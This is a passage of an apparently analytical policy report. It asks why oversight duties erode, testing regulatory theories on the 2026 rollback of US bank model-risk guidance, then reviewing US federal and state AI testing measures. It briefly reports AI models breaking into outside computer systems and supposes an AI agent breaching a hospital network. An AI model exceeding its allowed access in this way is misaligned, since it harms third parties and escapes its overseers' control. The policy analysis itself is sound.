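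Stigler's theory predicts that large banks will defend a rule whose fixed costs hurt their smaller rivals, and that small firms will get better terms than their market share would suggest. Stigler drew the second prediction from cases such as the US oil import quotas, which let the smallest refineries import 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8%.

The prediction about small banks held up in 2026, when the agencies aimed the new guidance mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The prediction about large banks failed. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports that the costs of the Dodd-Frank rules drove many smaller banks out of business, which the surviving banks should have welcomed. Yet the Bank Policy Institute, which represents leading banks, wanted the 2011 guidance repealed. An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among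 five weaknesses in Stigler's article, and this case supports that criticism. The theory also does not easily explain the timing, since banks wanted lighter supervision in 2012 and 2018 as well as in 2026.

The political scientist Marver Bernstein looked for the cause inside the agencies. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), he described a life cycle of gestation, youth, maturity and old age. A young agency has public support and a sense of mission. Its supporters then move on, and the agency deals mainly with the industry. Its staff come to value settled procedures and good relations with the firms they supervise.

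An agency's age can't explain why model-risk supervision tightened and then loosened so quickly. If age were the main cause, oversight would weaken gradually and rarely recover. But the OCC, which dates from 1863, wrote its most detailed manual on model risk in 2021 and withdrew it less than five years later. Bernstein's point about procedure is more useful. An agency that pursues paperwork problems as firmly as dangerous ones gives its critics a good reason to cut back on both, and the complaint that examiners cared too much about paperwork became the agencies' best argument for narrowing supervision.

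### Fading attention and the regulatory sine curve

The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public attention to a problem rises and falls in five stages. Experts know of the problem before the public notices it. The public then becomes alarmed and enthusiastic about solving it. People gradually realise what a solution would cost, they lose interest, and the issue settles at a lower level of attention. Downs added that programmes created during the enthusiastic stage often outlive it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested part of his theory on US federal organisations and found that their activity peaked during, or just after, the peak of public concern.

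That pattern fits the Dodd-Frank Act much better than the 2011 guidance. Few voters had ever heard of the guidance, so a loss of public attention could not have weakened it. Obscurity may even have protected it, because no politician could gain votes by attacking it.

Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, combined two explanations, fading attention and the advantage of organised groups, into what he called the "regulatory sine curve". In normal times banks outlobby investors, who are numerous and scattered. A crisis makes it worthwhile for ambitious politicians to organise the investors, and Congress passes a strict law. Once anger over the crisis subsides, the banks regain their advantage. Agencies implement the law half-heartedly, enforcement weakens, and Congress eventually cuts back the law.

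Coffee also explained why rules against system-wide risk are especially weak. Investors will defend rules against fraud, but they may side with banks on lending limits, because easy credit raises profits and creates jobs. Few voters care whether a threshold is $50 billion or $250 billion. He accepted that some cuts correct earlier mistakes. For example, the audit of internal controls that followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 cost small companies too much, and regulators and Congress soon relaxed it.

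The sine curve implies two testable predictions. Enforcement should soften before the written rules do, and cuts should come fastest where one party can control the whole government. The first prediction fits the events of 2025 and 2026, when the Fed redirected its examiners and began reviewing its outstanding MRAs (matters requiring attention) before the agencies replaced the guidance. The 2018 law fits the second less well. Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency at the time, but they needed Democratic votes to pass the law in the Senate, where the vote was 67 to 31.

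### Booms and optimism

Some economists put more weight on the state of the market than on lobbying. In *Regulatory Cycles*, Dagher (2018) compared ten financial booms that ended in crashes, from the South Sea Bubble of 1720 to Spain's housing bubble of the 2000s. In nearly all of them, governments loosened rules or supervision as the boom grew, then tightened them after the crash, when the party in power was usually voted out.

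Sweden's banking crisis of the early 1990s fits the pattern least well. The government had lifted restrictions on banks, but supervision did not weaken during the boom, and the response to the crisis was milder. Dagher suggests that strong institutions and low corruption explain why.

He offers a simple mechanism that requires neither corruption nor lobbying. Suppose a rule costs the economy $10 billion a year and would prevent $500 billion of losses in a crisis. It is worth keeping as long as the yearly chance of a crisis is above 10/500, or 2%. After a crash, people might put the chance at one in 20, or 5%. If they treat every quiet year as new evidence, their estimate after n quiet years is

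1 / (20 + n)

and it falls to 2% after 30 years. An honest politician and a well-informed voter would then agree to drop the rule, even if the rule was the reason for the quiet.

With these illustrative numbers, the estimate eight years after the Dodd-Frank Act would still be 1/28, or 3.6%, which is high enough to justify keeping the rule. Learning from quiet years therefore seems too slow to explain the 2018 law by itself. People may also forget the crisis, as Dagher suggests, or politicians may gain from acting early. In the model of this second possibility in *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022), competent politicians take risks with regulation to show voters that they are competent, which makes the cycle larger than it should be.

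The legal scholar Erik Gerding argued in 2006 that bubbles also weaken compliance with unchanged rules. While prices rise, fraud and recklessness are more profitable, losses stay hidden, and honest firms lose business to those that cut corners. If he is right, violations should increase before lawmakers loosen the rules. The German banks that underestimated default rates show that compliance can be poor even when the rules haven't changed, but not that a bubble caused it.

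*Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles* (2013) argues that regulators, who usually loosen rules in booms and tighten them in crises, should do the opposite. Tightening in a crisis can further reduce lending just when the economy needs more of it.

The evidence for a boom cycle has a serious gap because Dagher chose ten famous crashes, which leaves out booms in which governments loosened rules and nothing went wrong. His sample can show that loosening often precedes crashes, but not how often it leads to one. Supervision is also hard to measure. US financial regulators' staff numbers had fallen back to their mid-1980s level by the mid-2000s, as the theory predicts. But Ireland's central bank kept spending more on staff through the country's boom, while the government openly favoured a light touch.

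Dagher's result on costs is more useful for the recent US cycle. Using surveys of bank regulation from 2001 to 2011, he found that governments tightened rules more after crises that cost them more. Other banks covered much of the cost of the 2023 failures, so taxpayers had little to be angry about, which may be why the tightening came to nothing.

### Change without repeal

Political scientists who study welfare programmes have paid more attention to how a policy can weaken while its text stays the same. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, argued that opponents of a policy choose their method based on how hard it is to formally change the law and how hard it is to turn the existing policy to new ends. The second depends on how much discretion the policy leaves and how strong its supporters are.

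| | Existing policy is hard to redirect | Existing policy is easy to redirect |
|---|---|---|
| Formal change is hard | Drift: circumstances change and opponents block any update | Conversion: the people who run the policy use it differently |
| Formal change is easy | Layering: lawmakers add new rules on top of the old | Revision: lawmakers rewrite or repeal it |

Hacker's clearest example of drift is a 1974 US law on workplace benefits. A little-noticed clause exempted employers' self-funded health plans from state regulation. Employers rushed to set up such plans, and then only had to stop Congress from changing the clause. State protections covered a shrinking share of workers, though nobody had repealed them.

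He uses "drift" more narrowly than many regulators would, because he has a separate term, "conversion", for some of what they would call drift. For a bank, the effect is much the same whether examiners lose interest in a requirement or the number of models outgrows the staff who test them.

Hacker also says a policy is more likely to last if it leads people to build large organisations with high set-up costs, if it benefits sizeable organised groups, and if people make long-term plans around it. All three apply to model validation, which had become a profession inside banks, with senior members who opposed repeal.

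### Romano's case for expiry dates

The law professor Roberta Romano worries instead that bad rules last too long. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (2014), she argues that Congress legislates on finance in crises, when it knows least about what went wrong. Lawmakers adopt ready-made proposals and leave the hard questions to agencies in broad terms. She cites the Volcker rule and the consumer finance bureau that Congress created in 2010. She proposes that crisis laws expire after a few years unless Congress reviews and renews them.

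Some historical evidence supports her view. After the South Sea Bubble, Britain's Parliament banned companies from issuing shares to the public without its approval, and the ban lasted about a century. According to Dagher, it deeply affected England's financial and economic development. But the Dodd-Frank Act was easier to cut back than we would expect if flawed crisis laws generally persisted. Coffee argues that lawmakers usually fix the flaws in such laws quickly, and that an expiry date would mostly help the industry, which would only have to wait for the public to lose interest.

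The 2011 guidance is a poor example of a crisis law, since most of its ideas dated from 2000. Romano's remedy might still have improved it. A compulsory review in 2016 or 2021 would have given the agencies a reason to collect figures on what validators were catching, and they could have cited those figures in 2026 instead of general experience.

### Testing the accounts on the bank model guidance

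A good explanation should account for three facts. The guidance lasted fifteen years, the agencies replaced it in 2026 after leaving it in place from 2017 to 2020, and they kept effective challenge but removed most of the pressure on banks to practice it.

| Account | Lasted fifteen years | Replaced in 2026 but not in 2017–2020 | Principle kept, enforcement cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stigler: organised industries | No; the largest banks' lobby wanted repeal | No; banks wanted the same thing in both periods | Partly; a principle without enforcement costs banks little |
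| Bernstein: ageing agencies | Yes, but with steady decline | No | Partly; procedures outlive the will to enforce |
| Downs: fading attention | Partly; programmes can outlive public interest | No | Partly |
| Coffee: sine curve | No; erosion should have come sooner | No; one party held Congress and the presidency in 2017 and 2018 too | Yes; enforcement softens first |
| Dagher and Gerding: booms | No; markets rose for most of the 2010s | No; markets were strong in both periods | Partly; supervision loosens in booms |
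| Hacker: drift and layering | Yes; banks had built a profession around it | Partly; explains the order but not the date | Yes |
| Romano: crisis laws | Yes; rules without an expiry date persist | No | No |

Hacker's account explains this case best. The agencies first responded to the banks' complaints by layering. In 2018 and 2021 they added statements and regulations that limited how examiners could use the 2011 text but left the text itself unchanged. Meanwhile, banks' model inventories were growing faster than their validation teams, an example of drift. The agencies did not turn to revision until 2026.

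The 2013 guidance on leveraged lending had the same legal form and the same opponents as the model-risk guidance, but banks had not built a separate profession around it. In early 2018 the Comptroller of the Currency told banks that they could lend outside the guidance's limits if they did so safely. The OCC and the FDIC withdrew it in December 2025, four months before they replaced the model-risk guidance. The leveraged lending guidance may have lost force sooner because it had less support inside banks. But it also had a numerical limit that made banks lose identifiable deals, so the comparison is at best weak evidence for that explanation.

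None of the theories explains well why the change came in 2026. Legal form doesn't explain it, because the agencies could have withdrawn the guidance by letter at any time. Congress could have used its fast-track procedure after GAO's decision in October 2019, but Democrats controlled the House by then.

The most likely explanation is who ran the agencies and their priorities. The FDIC adopted the guidance in June 2017 under a chairman who had stayed on from the Obama administration. The Republican appointees who followed concentrated on the 2018 law and the legal status of guidance in general. That work was done by the time new leaders took over in 2025, and they targeted the content of supervision. They also had less independence from the White House, because a February 2025 executive order put the agencies' regulatory work, including the Fed's supervision of banks, under closer presidential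 control.

This also helps explain why the agencies kept the principle. Banks' own risk executives wanted a common standard, and no official would want to have abolished independent testing shortly before a bad model caused a bank to fail. Keeping the wording had no downside for the agencies and deprived critics of their easiest argument.

With seven theories and one case, some theory was bound to fit, so the comparison with other countries matters.

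### Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada, which have similar banking traditions, were strengthening their model-risk guidance while the United States was preparing to cut its own. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, published supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final text of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to replace a 2017 version that covered only deposit-taking institutions.

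| | US 2026 guidance | UK SS1/23 | Canada's E-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 17 April 2026 | 17 May 2024 | 1 May 2027 |
| Who is covered | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks, building societies and large investment firms that set capital with their own models | Federally regulated banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies |
| Who tests | Experts with enough independence to stay objective | Independent validators | Reviewers independent of the developers |
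| AI | Leaves out generative and agentic AI | No separate AI rules; AI can make a model more complex and so call for stricter checks | AI and machine learning are part of the definition of a model |

SS1/23 has five principles, which cover identifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and what to do when a model performs poorly. The last includes restrictions on a model's use, which the US agencies dropped in 2026. Banks must also make a named senior manager responsible for model risk, and British law lets the regulators fine or ban senior managers personally. The PRA's definition of a model allows for outputs that are not numbers, so it can cover a system that writes text. The PRA also wants banks to consider similar controls for important rule-based tools that don't count as models.

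E-23 covers models from design through review, use and monitoring to retirement, with stricter controls for riskier models. OSFI's definition of model risk includes harm to an institution's operations and reputation, while the US definition now covers only financial harm.

The UK text was still current in September 2026, when *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), a paper by researchers at the bank Santander, included the PRA's principles among the rules that shape banks' use of AI agents. Canada's version had not taken effect by late 2026, so examiners had little to relax. Either supervisor could enforce its text less strictly without changing it, and outsiders would probably not notice for some time because examination findings are confidential.

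**Legal form.** All three texts are supervisory guidance, which each supervisor could withdraw without asking the legislature. A sudden rollback is therefore possible in all three countries, but only the United States had one. British guidance is somewhat firmer in practice because a senior manager is personally liable. A manager who could lose their career over a bad model has a reason to listen to validators, however strict examiners are at the time.

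**Politics.** Coffee argues that rules last longer in the European Union because no single party can take control of it, while one US party can win both Congress and the presidency. Britain and Canada don't fit that argument well, since one party usually controls both the government and the lower house of parliament. SS1/23 stayed in force after the British government changed hands in 2024.

Appointments seem a better explanation. A new US president can soon choose the people who lead bank supervision at all three agencies. Sam Woods, who became head of the PRA in 2016, kept his job through the 2024 change of government, and Canada's superintendent serves a seven-year term. Still, British politicians have pressed for lighter regulation. In 2023 Parliament gave the PRA a secondary objective of supporting growth and competitiveness, and in December 2025 the Bank of England lowered its benchmark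 for banks' capital from about 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets. So far that pressure has affected capital more visibly than model-risk supervision.

**Industry structure.** The United States has more than 4,000 banks, most of them small and nearly all with a local member of Congress. Their complaints about needless validation were often fair and made a sympathetic case for changes that also helped much larger banks. The PRA avoided this problem by excluding banks that don't use their own models to set capital from SS1/23. Canada has a few dominant banks, but its E-23 also covers much smaller institutions. If small firms' complaints are what weakens such rules, E-23 should weaken before SS1/23 does.

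The contrast may also exist only because the British and Canadian texts are newer. The US guidance looked secure too in 2014, three years after its publication, and the FDIC had yet to adopt it. Britain and Canada faced the same technology and chose broader definitions, so banks' growing use of AI did not force supervisors to weaken their oversight. It is too early to know whether the British and Canadian duties will last longer than the US ones.

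### Conditions under which oversight duties weaken

The US record and the comparison with Britain and Canada suggest that the following conditions make an oversight duty more likely to weaken. The evidence is much stronger for some conditions than for others.

- A few organised firms pay for the duty while its benefits are spread across the public. US banks' trade groups pressed the agencies over guidance from 2018 onward, and depositors had no comparable lobby. This condition is almost always present, so it is a poor guide to timing.
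- The last disaster was long ago or cost taxpayers little. Dagher found weaker tightening after cheaper crises, and the capital proposal that followed the 2023 bank failures never took effect.
- The duty covers many small firms at a cost out of proportion to their risk. Regulators and Congress relaxed the Sarbanes-Oxley audit for this reason, and in October 2025 the OCC began its changes to model-risk supervision with community banks.
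- New political appointees can change both the text and its enforcement. This best fits the US timing, and the longer tenure of British and Canadian supervisors is consistent with it, but the evidence comes from only three countries.
- Enforcement depends on examiners' discretion. The Fed redirected its examiners six months before the agencies replaced the 2011 guidance.
- The work outgrows the people who do it. US banks' model inventories seem to have grown faster than their validation teams, although the surveys are hard to compare.
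- Nobody publishes what the checks catch. When the bank agencies narrowed the grounds for MRAs in 2026, they could dismiss the value of early warnings by citing supervisory experience, and their opponents had no public figures with which to answer them.

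## US federal AI testing: executive orders, voluntary accords and bills

Federal AI testing in the United States has depended heavily on who is president. In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest AI models to report their safety-test results to the government. Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, and signed his own testing order on 2 June 2026. Six AI companies made voluntary promises in September, and by December members of Congress had introduced three bills that would write testing into law, none of which has passed.

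### The 2023 order and what survived it

Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training or planning to train very large models. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and how it had performed in red-team tests, including tests of whether it could help people make biological weapons or find flaws in software. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

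A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well under half the threshold, so the order was aimed mostly at models that companies had yet to build.

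A fixed threshold of this kind can weaken as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, after two years a developer could match a model at the threshold with 1.1 × 10^25 operations and would not have to report the new model.

The order did not expressly require anyone to run a test, and a developer with a bad result only had to report it to the government. A developer could still release a model after finding that it could help a novice make a pathogen.

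An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can bind private companies only where Congress has given the president that power. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government demand information from companies about industrial capacity that matters for national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses faces up to a $10,000 fine or a year in prison. Republicans and some business groups objected that Congress had passed the act to secure military supplies and Biden was stretching it to supervise software.

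In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly. The bureau expected it to cover at most about 15 companies. The regulation was still a proposal when Trump took office, and it never took effect. If it had been finished, its legal basis would have been the 1950 act, so revoking the order would not have repealed it. But Republicans controlled both houses in 2025, and they could have used the Congressional Review Act, which gives a new Congress a fast-track procedure for overturning rules from the last months of the old one.

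The reporting duty ended with the order, but the federal testing body continued. The Commerce Department had announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not cover other frontier developers or provide for public reporting on the tests.

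In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". Its new mission was to help industry develop standards and to test for what officials called demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems and resist burdensome foreign regulation of American ones. The government kept a team that could test models, so this change was much smaller than the loss of the reporting duty.

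### Executive Order 14409

Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that administration officials spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI. He traces the change in their attitude to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cybersecurity abilities.

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave agencies 60 days to set up a multi-step testing process (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

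1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold on it.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials. A model that meets the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".
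4. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners.

The order imposes duties only on agencies. Developers do not have to take part, and the order's testing section must not be read as authorizing a mandatory licence or permit. The order does not specify what happens if the government finds something alarming during the 30 days. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

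The government tests only for cyber abilities under this process, so a model that lacked dangerous cyber abilities but was useful for making a pathogen would fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service sees gaps even within cybersecurity if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order provides no new money.

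The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. The paper also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, since none exist.

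The first proposal would protect the tests from developers' influence better than from the government's. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a research centre that depends on the department for contracts would be checking one of its sponsor's agencies. That is still better than no check. The bank agencies also wrote the standard for models and judged banks against it, but they published the standard, so banks and academics could argue with it. Outsiders can't do that with a classified benchmark. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, also stresses that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, makes the final decision.

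The rest of the process is secret too. The White House met its deadline of 1 August but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). One reported detail is an exemption for cheaper models that anyone can download (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). The threshold would already exclude any of these models that are too weak to be dangerous. Testing before release matters more for a dangerous one than for other models, because its developer can't recall it once people have downloaded it.

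### How voluntary the testing is

Ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Anthropic took its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. The administration had directed it to keep foreign nationals from using them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The directive relied on export controls, which are separate from the order. But any developer deciding whether to volunteer a model for testing now knew that the government could force a model off the market at short notice.

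In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Non-binding bank guidance had worked similarly.

Pressure of this kind can make a voluntary test effective, but only for as long as officials want to apply it. As with bank examinations, outsiders can't see how hard officials press or whether they treat companies alike. If officials stopped pressing, the text of the order would not change, and the public might not find out for months.

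### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump met AI company heads at the White House. The same day he signed Executive Order 14434, which made "Super Intelligence" the government's term for AI. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that the companies signed a separate accord. The signatories of the accord, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

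The accord came after a series of incidents in which AI models broke into outside computer systems. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* and the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describe it as having four parts.

- Each company adopts internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
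- Staff inside the company oversee the models, with enough power to stop them from getting into systems they should not.
- Independent outsiders assess the company's controls.
- An independent committee of the board reviews progress.

This resembles the three lines of defence at banks, with a board committee added, much like what JPMorgan's directors asked for after the bank's 2012 losses. The second part touches on the validators' main problem, a lack of power. But that part concerns models getting into systems, and the published terms don't require a company to hold back a model that an outside assessor found dangerous.

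The White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the accord "morally binding". If a company publicly promised an audit and then skipped it, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might bring a claim against it for deceiving consumers. Duball notes that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each company will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by that date, according to The Jerusalem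 Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The auditors oddly arrive a month before the standards they would audit against. Each company writes its own standards, so an auditor could find it fully compliant with weak ones. Auditors also have no deadline for finishing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, further objects that nobody audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from an accreditation rule, but the objection is sound because each company chooses and pays its own auditor.

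Supporters of the accord include Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who said "this is a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions open. One advantage of a voluntary accord is speed. The companies expect to have auditors about three months after signing, which no US regulation could have achieved.

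The table scores the three federal measures, as written, on the five features, with each score in brackets.

| Feature | 2023 order (EO 14110) | 2026 order (EO 14409) | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above a computing threshold (2) | Developers that volunteer models with strong cyber abilities (1) | Six companies that signed (1) |
| What is tested | Whatever dangers the developer tested for (1) | Cyber abilities only (1) | Abilities and behaviour, by the company's own standards (1) |
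| Who tests | The developer (0) | Government agencies, led by the NSA (2) | Company staff and an auditor the company hires (1) |
| What a bad result triggers | A report to the government (1) | Nothing stated (0) | Nothing stated (0) |
| What happens to those who do not comply | A small fine or, in theory, prison (1) | Nothing (0) | Nothing (0) |

The 2026 order improves on Biden's 2023 order by using government testers, who have no stake in the release, but Biden's order was stronger on coverage and compliance. None of the three measures gives anyone the authority to stop a dangerous model, an authority the bank agencies dropped from their guidance in 2026.

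### The bills in Congress

All three of the main bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer). None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act, the oldest, grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that became a formal bill in seven weeks, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the first version in July 2026. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act followed in the week of 4 December, as did the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House.

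Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill, which Politico published in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill then before Congress, and that Anthropic said it would rewrite a clause that would override some state laws.

| Proposal | What is tested | Who tests | What a bad result triggers |
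|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Advanced models, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | The government may block the model |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models, before release | Independent verification organisations | No approval, so no release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier models against government standards, before the developer uses or releases them | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary may block release |
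| Anthropic's draft | Advanced models | Evaluators who need no licence | A block only if the government shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk |

All four proposals target the companies that build the most capable models. The FRONTIER Act's July version based duties on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The earlier discussion draft placed its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, ArcaMax reported. Revenue is easier to check than computing power, and a revenue threshold spares small firms, whose complaints helped weaken bank supervision. But it would miss a well-funded laboratory that built a dangerous model before selling anything.

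Supporters of having independent verifiers test AI argue that government can't keep up with the technology. Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of verifiers would work better than rules fixed in law. But competition could push verifiers to be lenient if developers choose among them, so it matters a lot who can revoke a verifier's licence. The SAFE AI Act avoids this problem by using government staff. They would resemble the examiners who work inside the largest banks, but JPMorgan's examiners missed the London Whale trades for months.

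The proposals differ mainly in who has to prove what after a bad test result. Suppose tests suggest a one-in-ten chance that a new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator could withhold approval until the developer resolved the doubt. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge that catastrophe was imminent, and it would probably fail with that evidence. Bank examiners face a milder version of this problem under their new test of material harm.

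A court hearing protects developers from officials who might block a model for political reasons, which is a real risk when the regulator answers to the president. But a law could let the government block a model first and then give the developer a quick appeal. That would guard against abuse without leaving a dangerous model on sale during the case.

**Enforcement.** A licence requirement is the simplest rule to enforce, because releasing a model without a licence is itself the violation. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards for a developer to breach, so it relies more on the government's power to block a model. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital could sue the developer, even if the regulator had no interest in enforcing the developer's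 other duties.

The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three bills that deals directly with the pace of development. It would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They consider the bill the strongest of the three, but mainly criticize it because most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

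### Easy to revoke and easy to restore

Biden's Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months. Trump could revoke it without publishing a draft, taking comments or winning a vote, and the next president will be able to revoke Executive Order 14409 the same way. The 2011 bank guidance was about as easy to withdraw, but a profession had developed around it. The reporting duty in Biden's order applied to a handful of companies for about a year, too short a time for anyone's career to depend on it.

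Testing could also return because executive orders are easy to sign. The president who revoked the old order signed the new one less than 17 months later. He didn't have to wait for Congress, which Duball describes as at an impasse over AI legislation. The 2023 duty would probably have survived January 2025 if Congress had written it into law, but restoring it after a later repeal could have taken far longer than 17 months.

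Testing came back in a different form, though. The old order covered biological and other dangers as well as cyberattacks, and it required companies to report. The new one covers the danger that alarmed officials in April 2026 and makes participation voluntary. When restoring a duty depends on whoever is in office, they are likely to restore the part that addresses the latest scare, and a danger that hasn't yet made news may stay untested.

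A law would give more lasting protection, but Congress is unlikely to pass one soon. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then take control of Congress, which should help. But Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

Even if the SAFE AI Act became law in July 2027, most of its requirements would start in January 2029, the month the next president takes office. Appointees who had no part in the law would then decide how strictly to apply it.

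## US state and city AI laws: audits proposed, dropped and delayed

Several states have passed laws on AI testing while Congress has debated it. Legislators in California and New York proposed outside audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, but neither state's final law requires them. Colorado repealed its requirement for yearly assessments before it took effect. New York City has enforced a law on bias audits of hiring tools since 2023, but few employers seem to post their audits. In July 2026, however, Illinois became the first state to require frontier developers to hire an outside auditor.

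### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, passed the California legislature in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. The bill required developers to assess whether a model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as an attack with mass casualties or $500 million in damage. They had to keep the test results for as long as the model was available and for five years afterward, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. SB 1047 also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and required them to be able to shut a model down.

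From January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complied with the law. That check would not necessarily have involved testing the model. Internal auditors at banks do similar work when they check that validations happen on time. An earlier draft, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have started the audits in 2028, so lawmakers tightened this duty before sending the bill to the governor.

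The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum would have been $20 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". OpenAI and other large technology companies had also opposed it.

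Wiener tried again with SB 53. In July 2025 the bill still required yearly third-party audits and applied to developers with more than $100 million in revenue, according to a California State Assembly analysis (2025). By then the earlier requirement that developers be able to shut down a model had become a requirement to disclose whether they could. Lawmakers then removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that they weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

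The law replaced most of SB 1047's requirements with disclosure duties. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it tests for and handles catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model, including any role outside testers played, and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

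| Feature | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Score | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | 2 | Mainly frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | 1 |
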